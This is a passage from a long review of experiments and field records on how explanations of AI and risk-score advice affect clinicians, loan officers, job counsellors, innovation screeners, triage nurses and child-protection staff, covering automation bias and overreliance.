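With heat maps, radiologists followed correct scores 9.7 percentage points more often but overruled wrong scores 6.9 points less often, a pattern closer to the medical students' than to the factory workers'. A radiologist who sees a shadow at the highlighted spot still has to decide whether it is a lesion. The radiologists' overall improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, as the heat maps didn't help them find more lesions. The figures imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of lesion-free X-rays with the score alone and 77%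 with the map.

That improvement makes sense because the AI alone rarely raised a false alarm, though it found only 71.4% of lesions, while the radiologists erred on the side of caution. A map with nothing suspicious on it may have reassured them. In a clinic with many healthy patients, the improvement could prevent much unnecessary follow-up.

These results don't contradict Jabbour's. Senoner and colleagues used models that made ordinary errors, and the task was to find a lesion or a missing part, which has a single location that a heat map can mark. Jabbour and colleagues used a model that made systematic errors, and asked about conditions, such as heart failure, that clinicians diagnose partly from tests and history. Heat maps don't always help specialists, however. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which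 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone (82.5% right), then with an AI's prediction (87.7%), then with a heat map as well (88.5%). The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

### Boxes, examples and sentences

Radiology software can present explanations for its advice in several ways, with different effects. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other American institutions had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds of explanation by hand, so each was as good as an expert could make it.

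| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (six cases) | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong (two cases) | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did better with boxes when the AI was right, and the small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. They also spent less time considering the advice when they saw boxes. The researchers attribute both results to what they call simple trust, meaning that physicians accepted the advice sooner, whether or not it was right. Physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful and reported no clear difference in confidence, so asking them would not have revealed the effect. Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment does not show whether either was better than advice alone.

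In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some with a prose explanation of the AI's advice, some with a visual explanation, some with both and some with neither. Prose explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. The study also distinguished the quality of the explanation from that of the advice, because an AI can describe an X-ray accurately and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Accurate explanations made people more likely to agree with wrong advice, and explanations full of errors lowered their performance when the advice was right. Explanations helped when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong.

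This is the "plausible but wrong" problem that Fok and Weld described. Better language models might make it more common, because more of their individual statements would be right.

The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with a scan and a short history, and varied the format of a language model's explanation. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary on the site HealthManagement, they did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists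 more to check against the scan than a list does.

### Drug doses in intensive care

Most hospital risk scores come from tables of measurements rather than images, and explanations of them are usually feature attributions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested such explanations with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with a list of the most important features.

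| Information shown | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI's doses and important features | 85 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The AI's suggestion clearly changed what doctors prescribed. Adding the list of features made no further difference and took no extra time. Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that the suggestion alone may already have had all the influence it could, that the list may have been too simple, or that doctors may have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring it. Several doctors also said the listed features made no physiological sense to them.

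Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher were no more likely to follow advice that came with an explanation. This is another reason to distrust ratings as a measure of how explanations affect decisions.

The experiment measured influence, not the quality of decisions, because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis. It therefore can't show whether the features helped doctors resist bad suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on psychiatric drugs that did test this and found that explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

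### How often automation bias occurs

Explanations can only increase or reduce the influence that an AI's output already has. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured that influence among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. They judged half of the images in each round under time pressure.

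Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when an expert had been right alone and switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. The rate was about 7%, in line with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This definition is strict because it excludes cases in which the expert was already wrong and the AI made the answer worse. The rate can also be low because the AI rarely contradicts a correct estimate. If an expert makes 100 estimates and the AI contradicts a correct one only 14 times, seven switches would be 7% of all estimates but half of the cases in which the AI could have misled the expert.

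In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Time pressure increased that weight. It didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Mistakes may therefore be worse in a busy emergency department than experiments without time pressure suggest. On average, though, the AI improved the experts' estimates.

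### Experience as protection

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations harm only beginners. In the pathology experiment, participants with more professional experience tended to rely less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own unaided estimates. Nagendran and colleagues found no link between years of experience and how closely doctors followed the AI's suggested fluid doses, but more experienced doctors came very slightly closer to its vasopressor doses. The tasks may explain the difference, since an experienced pathologist can see when a cell count looks wrong, while even senior doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis.

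Neither study shows whether experience changes the effect of an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues describe an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations improved accuracy among physicians who weren't specialists in the task but not among specialists. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the AI was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than typical examples did only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped radiologists more only if it reported low confidence. Radiologists may need no help with an obvious pneumonia but benefit from having a subtle one pointed out. Each person reviewed only eight cases, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it.

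Explanations of wrong advice also do more harm to skilled clinicians, as theory predicts. Among the medical students, these explanations reduced accuracy by 10.0 points where first answers were most accurate and by 2.6 points where first answers were least accurate. If the same holds for practising doctors, a hospital that tests explanations on trainees will tend to overestimate how much the explanations help consultants.

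### From images and prose to risk scores

Few experiments put feature attributions beside the kind of prediction a triage nurse sees. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) came close in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which showed 10 clinicians in Italy predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed or could stay at home. Each case came with a SHAP chart and two other explanations. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although half were wrong and the clinicians knew that some were. They must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones.

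This may not be severe overreliance, because a prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and a clinician could reasonably disagree with the hospital. The researchers also showed all the correct predictions first, which may have built trust. Since nobody saw a prediction without explanations, the study can't show whether SHAP made agreement more or less likely. The clinicians preferred SHAP to the other two methods.

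Other studies have gaps of their own:

- *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so any form of persuasion would have looked like an improvement.
- Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), found that a numerical risk of death made clinicians' prognoses more accurate but didn't change their main decisions about palliative care and planning. They left explanations for later work.
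- *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has a better design. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's dose, then with reasons, and in ten cases the researchers secretly shuffled the reasons. But the measure for comparing real and shuffled reasons combines accuracy with confidence, so a gain on it need not mean better doses.

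Research on clinicians' opinions of attributions is easier to find. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of 63 surgeons and physicians ordering blood products before operations, who accepted and trusted the AI more when they saw clinician-friendly explanations instead of raw SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, one heart clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it matched "what I would have guessed at first glance", and another didn't know what a SHAP value was. Matching a clinician's first guess makes an explanation plausible, but a clinician who looks for that match will be reassured even when the model makes the same mistake they did.

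Emergency departments already use software that assigns triage levels, but none of these experiments compares a triage level alone with the same level plus reasons. Overreliance on the software's output probably extends to triage, since it appeared with X-ray ratings, medicine choices and tumour percentages. The benefit of heat maps probably doesn't extend to triage, because a heat map shows the reader where to look in an image, while a list of measurements gives a nurse no comparable way to check a forecast.

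Narrative explanations of a risk score should also be persuasive, because a language model can write as fluent an argument for a score as for a medicine. A list of attributions contains no argument, and the closest evidence suggests that it has less effect, for better or worse. Showing the intensive-care doctors the important features did not change their prescriptions beyond the effect of the AI's suggestion alone. Similarly, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter did not improve the fraud analysts' decisions in the larger of the two retailer studies.

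## Field experiments inside organisations

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the decisions had no consequences for a customer or patient. In field experiments, researchers change what reviewers see during real work and, where possible, follow the cases to learn how they turned out. Such experiments are rare, partly because an organisation has to give some of its staff a display that may prove worse. Field experiments that compare an AI's output with and without reasons have had conflicting results. Reasons improved decisions at a microloan company and worsened them at a public employment service. In an innovation competition, they made screeners more likely to follow the AI but no more accurate.

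### Microloans with 12 facts or 70

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The researchers varied how much information loan officers had about each applicant, whether the officers worked with an AI, and whether they could see the AI's reasons.

*Better together* (2025), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, where Lu works, describes the two amounts of information. The small file had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and repayment history with other microlenders. The large file added about 60 more, most of which loan officers don't normally see. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, spending on online gaming cards, phone use, and how often the applicant visited cinemas, malls or hospitals.

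Lu and Zhang based the design on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They expected officers to think more deliberately when the task was harder and when they could compare their own reasoning with someone else's. The large file made the task harder, and the AI's reasons gave officers something to compare with their own.

| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
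|---|---|---|
| Officers, before the company had AI | 12 items | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | About 70 items | 10.6% |
| Officers with the AI and its reasons | 12 items | About 10.3% |
| AI alone | About 70 items | 5.2% |
| Officers with the AI and its reasons | About 70 items | 3.1% |

(The 10.3% assumes that the "2.5% drop" in the article means 2.5 percentage points.)

These figures omit the score-only condition, but the abstract of *1 + 1 > 2?* gives its result in words. Officers did no better than the AI alone when they had the large file without the reasons, or the reasons with only the small file. Officers who had both the large file and the reasons brought the default rate significantly below the AI's.

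This is complementarity, which few of the laboratory experiments found. Still, most of the improvement came from the AI and the extra data. Replacing officers who had 12 items of data with an AI that had 70 cut the default rate by 7.6 percentage points, and adding officers who could see the AI's reasons cut it by another 2.1.

Lu and Zhang attribute the 2.1 points to the reasons drawing the officers' attention to some features, which the officers then connected with others they had overlooked. For example, the AI might mark an applicant down for spending a lot of time at entertainment venues. An officer with 12 items has nothing to check this against. An officer with the large file might notice that the applicant is at the same cinema every weekday from four until midnight, and realise that the applicant works there.

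The AI also had the data on the cinema visits, so the officer in this example adds only the general knowledge that cinemas have staff. Theory suggests that reasons help reviewers who have information the model lacks. The loan result widens that condition slightly, because ordinary knowledge of how people live can be enough if the file contains facts to apply it to.

The explanations also affected how the microloan company treated men and women. The AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and its decisions showed a gender gap. Officers who reconsidered its recommendations tended to narrow the gap while defaults fell, perhaps because they replaced crude information about a group with better evidence about the individual. In simulated lending, by contrast, some people who saw that a score penalised applicants for their race and gender approved riskier loans for the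 sake of fairness.

A default rate covers only the loans a company makes, so it can also fall because officers refuse more applicants. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate, so refusals probably don't explain the whole fall. Lu warns that data are expensive, and advises managers with limited data to consider whether to spend their budget on training a good AI or on getting more data. He adds that encouraging people to work with an AI isn't necessary in every context.

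### Reasons that contradict one another

The 2.1 points depend on officers overriding the AI in the right cases. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) studied how they pick those cases. In this field experiment, officers and an algorithm evaluated loan applications with limited or rich information, and officers either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. When Arizona State University asked Lu how the experiment encouraged officers to disagree with the algorithm, he pointed to this difference in access to the reasons.

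Seeing the reasons made officers' overrides more selective but not much more frequent. To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applications.

| | Overrides | Algorithm was wrong | Algorithm was right | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 50 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| With reasons | 50 | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| With reasons, but overriding freely | 200 | 60 | 140 | −80 |

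When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding the algorithm helps only on applications where it is more likely wrong than right. If the algorithm is accurate, there are few such applications, and officers who keep overriding it soon run out of them. This fits *The Power of Disagreement*, which found that disagreement had a large but nonlinear effect. Lu says that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

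The useful overrides came mainly when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant, counting a steady income against them but a low loan-to-income ratio in their favour, although both suggest the applicant can afford the loan. Officers who noticed such contradictions were more likely to override the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did. Simply judging applicants differently from the algorithm led to more disagreement but not to better joint decisions.

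This may be because contradictory reasons mark cases that the model fits badly. But SHAP can also give related features opposite signs when the prediction is sound, because it has to split their joint effect on the score between them. A lender could test the cue on its own data by having a program find past applications with contradictory reasons and comparing the model's error rate on those with its error rate on the rest. If the model makes more errors on the contradictory cases, the program could also flag new ones for a closer look, whether or not officers read the reasons.

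The overrides mostly rescued good applicants. Lu reports fewer wrongful refusals and no significant increase in approvals that ended in default.

The two loan papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because they share two authors, test the same combinations of information and reasons, and may draw on related data. Wang and colleagues report that officers and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, by an amount that varied with the combination, whereas Lu and Zhang found an advantage over the AI only when officers had both the reasons and the large file. Both papers support giving officers the reasons together with a large file, but the evidence for giving reasons with a small file is much weaker.

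### Job counsellors and the college degree

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) found in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* that explanations did harm at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed there, a counsellor must assess the risk that the person will still be out of work a year later. Much like a triage nurse or loan officer, the counsellor has a file, a score and a person to talk to, but cannot check the forecast that day.

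The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at six job centres. A model built from decision trees gave each jobseeker a score for their risk of staying unemployed and a rating of low, medium or high. At three centres, 77 counsellors saw only the score and rating. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw a SHAP list of six features. When the rating was high, the list contained only features that had raised the score. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and they stated how confident they were. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

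Wan and colleagues used the centres without SHAP to find out where counsellors' judgements differed from the model's ratings. They identified which features were associated with higher ratings from the model, and which were associated with counsellors raising or lowering those ratings. The two conflicted on one feature, college education. The model tended to rate people with a college education as more likely to stay unemployed, while counsellors tended to lower these people's ratings.

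The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk. When the list of six features did not include college education, counsellors who saw the list were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the score and rating. When the list did include it, they were 13.9 points less accurate. Counsellors at the score-only centres were about as accurate on cases where the list would have included college education as on other cases, so these cases were not simply harder.

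A further analysis separates the ratings counsellors kept from those they changed. The table shows the effect of adding the SHAP list, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| College education on the list? | Counsellor's action | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kept the high rating | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
| No | Changed it | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| Yes | Kept the high rating | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
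| Yes | Changed it | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

When the list included college education, counsellors' decisions to keep a rating and their decisions to change one both appear to have become less accurate. This suggests that counsellors had become worse at choosing which ratings to change. If the list had only made them more likely to follow the model, or only less likely, one kind of decision could have become less accurate while the other improved. Counsellors who saw the list and kept the rating were also more confident than their colleagues without the list.

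Wan and colleagues' explanation is that when a counsellor disagrees with a listed risk, thinking the disagreement through takes effort and draws attention away from everything else. A counsellor who believes that graduates find work easily, for example, will be struck by a list that names a degree as a risk. If a 58-year-old graduate left her last job by mutual agreement, the model might count all three facts as risks. The counsellor fixes on the degree, decides that the model has made a silly mistake and lowers the rating, forgetting how hard it can be to find work at 58.

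The list drew attention to the college degree among the people most likely to object to it, even though the degree was probably a minor factor in the model. In the researchers' simplified version of the model's behaviour, a college education changed the rating much less than being over 56 or receiving a subsidy for social integration.

Counsellors' views of graduates may also have had some value. In the score-only centres, ratings that counsellors changed were 43 points less accurate overall than ratings they kept, but only 16 points less accurate where the list would have included college education. In centres that showed the list, the gap for those cases was about 27 points. Counsellors without the list may have weighed the degree sensibly against the rest of the file, while those who saw it listed took it as a reason to disagree with the score. The experiment didn't measure what counsellors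 looked at, so the explanation based on attention is an inference from this pattern.

The results are also less certain than one would expect from the number of cases, because the researchers assigned whole job centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even the most extreme result would therefore occur by chance at least one time in 20, so the paper's much smaller error probabilities are probably too low. If graduates happened to find jobs less easily around the three centres with SHAP, lowering their ratings would have looked like a worse decision there. This is a real possibility because the pandemic began partway through the experiment and may have hit some local job markets harder than others.

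### Persuasive reasons for rejecting a proposal

A team led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School tested reasons written by a language model, which neither the loan papers nor the employment study did. The team worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 participants decided which of 48 real entries to its 2024 challenge on health equity were good enough for the next round. Of these participants, 72 were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 were community volunteers.

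Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or that recommendation with a written rationale. Together the screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

The experiment has produced several papers, and their conclusions about the quality of decisions have changed.

| Version | Following the AI | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
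| 2024 working paper | Rationales raised it by 12 points on subjective criteria, with no clear effect on objective ones | Not among the main results |
| 2025 conference paper | Higher with AI, especially for advice to reject | Better with AI than without, but no better with rationales than with recommendations alone |
| 2026 version | Higher with rationales, especially for advice to reject | Recommendations alone improved it, but recommendations with rationales did not |

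*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, mainly measured how much AI advice influenced screeners. Screeners who had AI help, with or without rationales, were 9 points more likely to fail an entry than those who had none. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, described the version with rationales as "particularly effective" because screeners followed it more, but following it more would be a benefit only if the advice was good.

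The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), also reports signs that the rationales led people to reject unusual entries with high potential.

The 2026 version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable still. It reports that rationales led screeners to reject substantially more entries that a panel of experts thought should advance, and made screeners less likely to correct the AI when it was wrong. The researchers describe the rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

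The 2025 and 2026 versions both found that adding rationales brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. They differ on whether screeners with rationales still did better than screeners with no AI. The 2026 analysis deserves the most weight because it is the latest, but it doesn't prove that rationales made overall decisions worse than recommendations alone did. One group can show a clear gain over screeners with no AI and another can fail to, even when the two groups don't clearly differ from each other. The extra wrongful rejections are more direct evidence of harm.

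The working paper's different results for objective and subjective criteria fit the idea that explanations are safest when people can check them. If GPT-4 fails an entry on a factual criterion, the screener can check the entry. If it fails an entry for lacking quality, the screener can't check that in the same way, and a fluent argument has more influence. Screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 failed an entry on objective grounds were also more likely to override it, particularly if they were shown a rationale. But nobody assigned people to click more, so they may have done so because they already had doubts. The effects were similar for people with and without a connection to MIT Solve, so familiarity with the competition gave no obvious protection.

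Screeners may accept a recommendation to reject more easily because rejecting doesn't commit them to anything. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a technology company's site, adds that people tend to weigh negative information more heavily than positive. It reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not its recommendation came with a rationale, compared with 54% when they couldn't see its advice. Most of the influence therefore came from the recommendation, and the rationale mattered mainly for rejections.

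The experiment used proposals for health projects, not risk cases. Nobody will learn whether most of the rejected projects would have worked, so the researchers judged the quality of decisions by comparing them with those of four experts, who can be wrong. GPT-4 also generated both the recommendation and the rationale by the same process, so there was no separate risk model for the rationale to explain.

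A competition that rejects too many entries also loses its best ones, but a bank might welcome narratives that made its fraud analysts more willing to block payments. Okoone reports that the researchers say this caution could be useful in fraud detection and compliance screening.

### Why reasons helped in some workplaces and not others

Contradictions in the explanations helped loan officers, but screeners in the 2025 paper were misled by coherence, following GPT-4 more when its narrative was persuasive and consistent across criteria. Consistency is a poor sign of accuracy in a language model's prose, because such models write coherently whether or not the recommendation is right. Feature attributions are not smoothed into a narrative, so contradictions in them stay visible. A bank that has a language model turn its SHAP lists into smooth paragraphs may therefore hide the contradictions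 that made the explanations valuable to loan officers, even if every rank and direction is correct. The bank could ask the model to point out reasons that conflict, but none of these experiments tested that.

Reviewers also need information to compare the reasons with. The large file gave loan officers this information, and a conversation or a visit might too. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* studied company records from small-business lending and found that officers added more to profits when they collected and used soft information, which is what they learn about a borrower beyond the standard data. The job counsellors could also gather such information, since they usually met jobseekers in person, so access to information can't be the whole explanation.

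Counsellors and loan officers both overrode a model whose reasons looked odd to them. But a list of reasons that contradicts the reviewer shows only that one of them is wrong, so it is not evidence about the model in the way that a self-contradictory list is. Wan and colleagues accept that in another setting the reviewer's belief could contain knowledge that the model lacks, so drawing attention to the conflict might improve decisions. They think an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will help or harm. It can at least check afterwards. For example, if fraud analysts distrust "new delivery address" as a warning sign because so many customers send gifts, the bank can check how often they were right when they approved such payments.

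Workload is harder to assess because none of the experiments varied time pressure. In the apartment-price experiment, more information on the screen seemed to stop people noticing an odd case, while loan officers did best when they had the most to read. The officers may have had more time or been better at reading files. Either way, the lender has to pay for the time spent reading. If a microloan is worth €500 and a default loses all of it, 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans save €10.50 per loan. At €30 an hour, that pays for 21 minutes of an officer's time per loan, including time spent on applications the officer refuses.

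Feedback could matter more than any of this. The job counsellors never learned how accurate their assessments were, so those who misjudged graduates had no reason to change their view. Wan and colleagues recommend showing counsellors where they and the model have each been wrong, and explaining why the model might link a degree with longer unemployment. The employment service could test feedback by sending half of its centres regular reports on how jobseekers fared after counsellors changed their ratings, with the results grouped by the features on the list.

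## Records from systems in use

Few organisations run experiments on their reviewers, but nearly all record their reviewers' decisions. These records come from real caseloads, where decisions have consequences, and sometimes span several years. They rarely include a group of reviewers who saw the score without an explanation, so they are better evidence of how people use scores than of what explanations add.

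### Triage levels explained in sentences

In American emergency departments, a nurse gives each arriving patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends this level at three departments in one health system, and shows the software under the name TriageGO.

A model uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chance of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. If the chance of critical care or surgery is high enough, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and the reasons for it, which the software writes in ordinary language from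 that patient's SHAP values. The nurse then chooses a level and may ignore the recommendation.

The original evaluation is Taylor and colleagues' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), published in NEJM AI. It compared the 180 days before each department adopted the software with the 180 days after, about 175,000 visits in all.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
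|---|---|---|
| High urgency (1–2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Middle (3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Low urgency (4–5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Patients at the low levels can often go to a fast track where staff treat them without a bed. This probably explains much of the fall in the median stay, from 311 minutes to 292, even though the departments handled 9.6% more visits. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the evaluation, patients at the high levels reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Nurses also became better at identifying patients who would later die in hospital or need intensive care. The evaluation didn't establish whether these changes improved patients' health.

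A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Here the two periods fall in opposite halves of the year. The departments started using the software between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023, and for a department that started on either of those dates, the comparison would be between a winter before and a summer after. Respiratory illness is more common in winter, so some of the shift towards low urgency might have happened anyway. Season alone is unlikely to produce a shift this large, and the researchers adjusted the length of stay for such differences, which reduced the 19-minute gain to about 16 minutes. But hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic in those years, and the people who evaluated the software had created it.

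Nurses saw a recommended level, the reasons for it, and a question asking whether they agreed all at once, so even a perfect adjustment could only estimate their combined effect. The level alone could have produced every change in the table, or the reasons may have persuaded nurses who would have ignored the level by itself. The hospitals could test this fairly cheaply by hiding the reasons on randomly chosen shifts while still showing the level.

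Hospitals have little financial reason to find out which part of the display helps, because the extra money comes from treating more patients either way. Levin and colleagues found that revenue rose by $15.4 million, and estimate that between $0.9 million and $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin, depending on how one counts a hospital's fixed costs.

### Nurses who agreed with the software

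Nurses who often agreed with the software were generally more accurate than the software alone, and nurses who seldom agreed were less accurate than it. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may have been better nurses, so the difference is not clear evidence for following the recommendation.

A more accurate nurse can agree with the software more often than a less accurate one, even if neither relies on it. Suppose two nurses sort patients into urgent and not urgent without seeing the software's ratings, which are right 80% of the time. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with the software in 74% of cases (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), while a nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%.

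The same problem affects any company that monitors how often its staff override a model. A fraud analyst with a high override rate may be stubborn, or may be assigned the unusual cases.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, exposed child-protection staff to conditions that no agency could ethically have created as an experiment. The county's child-protection hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of administrative records into a score from 1 to 20 reflecting the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, staff can decline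 to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool computed some scores from false inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data cover 11,802 calls. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

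Staff used the tool. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have scored 18 or more for removal, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they were choosing different families.

But staff didn't follow the score when it was badly wrong. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of calls whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated high-risk families about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly resisted these only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57% of the calls mistakenly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all calls flagged.

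Staff could have produced these results without noticing that a score was wrong. They had heard the caller and could open the same records that the tool was supposed to use, so they may have judged the family to be at risk whatever the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

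### Whether reasons would have helped

The hotline staff saw only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have exposed the fault or made it worse.

In an invented example, the county has investigated a family three times, but the faulty query returns zero and the score comes out at 9. If the screen also showed "no earlier investigations, −4", someone who had just read the family's history would see at once that the input was false. Someone with less time might accept that line as the history and never open the records. This second outcome is quite plausible, because people who got prose explanations in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues opened fewer of the documents.

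The study is good evidence that reviewers can catch bad scores when they have their own access to the facts, but it doesn't show whether explanations help or hurt. A bank that wants the same protection should at least keep the full case data one click away from any explanation.

### What the staff knew beyond the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. After about five years of use, the tool still caused tension. Staff weighed the score against details of the family's situation that the model didn't capture, and against their own beliefs about what the model could and couldn't do. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool.

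Screeners also had a problem that no explanation could fix. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, but the screener has to decide whether today's allegation calls for a visit. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would be explaining a prediction about a different question. Overriding a score can therefore be sensible even when the score is accurate, and an experiment that counted every such override as underreliance would record some sound decisions as errors.

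GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by researchers who studied the same tool, describes one worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison sentence from ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". GroupLens reports that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. This supports their discretion, but it doesn't prove that old records are useless for predicting harm. A fact that a worker finds irrelevant may still be statistically useful to a model, as with the college degrees that job counsellors disbelieved.

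### Scores in the middle

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Unlike interviews, the transcripts don't rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen subset of the reports. The display also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, but gave no reasons for the score.

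Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the ones in between. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. They saw no sign that caseworkers resisted the tool on principle, but the scores were often uninformative. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance.

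When a score differed from their own view, caseworkers said the tool gave too much weight to history and certain risk factors and took no account of context. The screen listed no reasons for the score, so they supplied their own. They may often have been right, but they could use the same excuse to dismiss any score. A feature attribution would at least let them check whether history had driven the score in a particular case.

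The neglect of middle scores is a problem for a fraud desk, because its analysts review only cases with middle scores. If they treat a 0.62 the way these caseworkers treated an 11, the bank is paying for a score that nobody uses, and any benefit would have to come from the reasons shown with it. The trial at the online retailer provides little evidence of such a benefit. However, the caseworkers were new to the tool when the recordings began and might have learned to use middle scores later.

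### Loan officers who overrule the model

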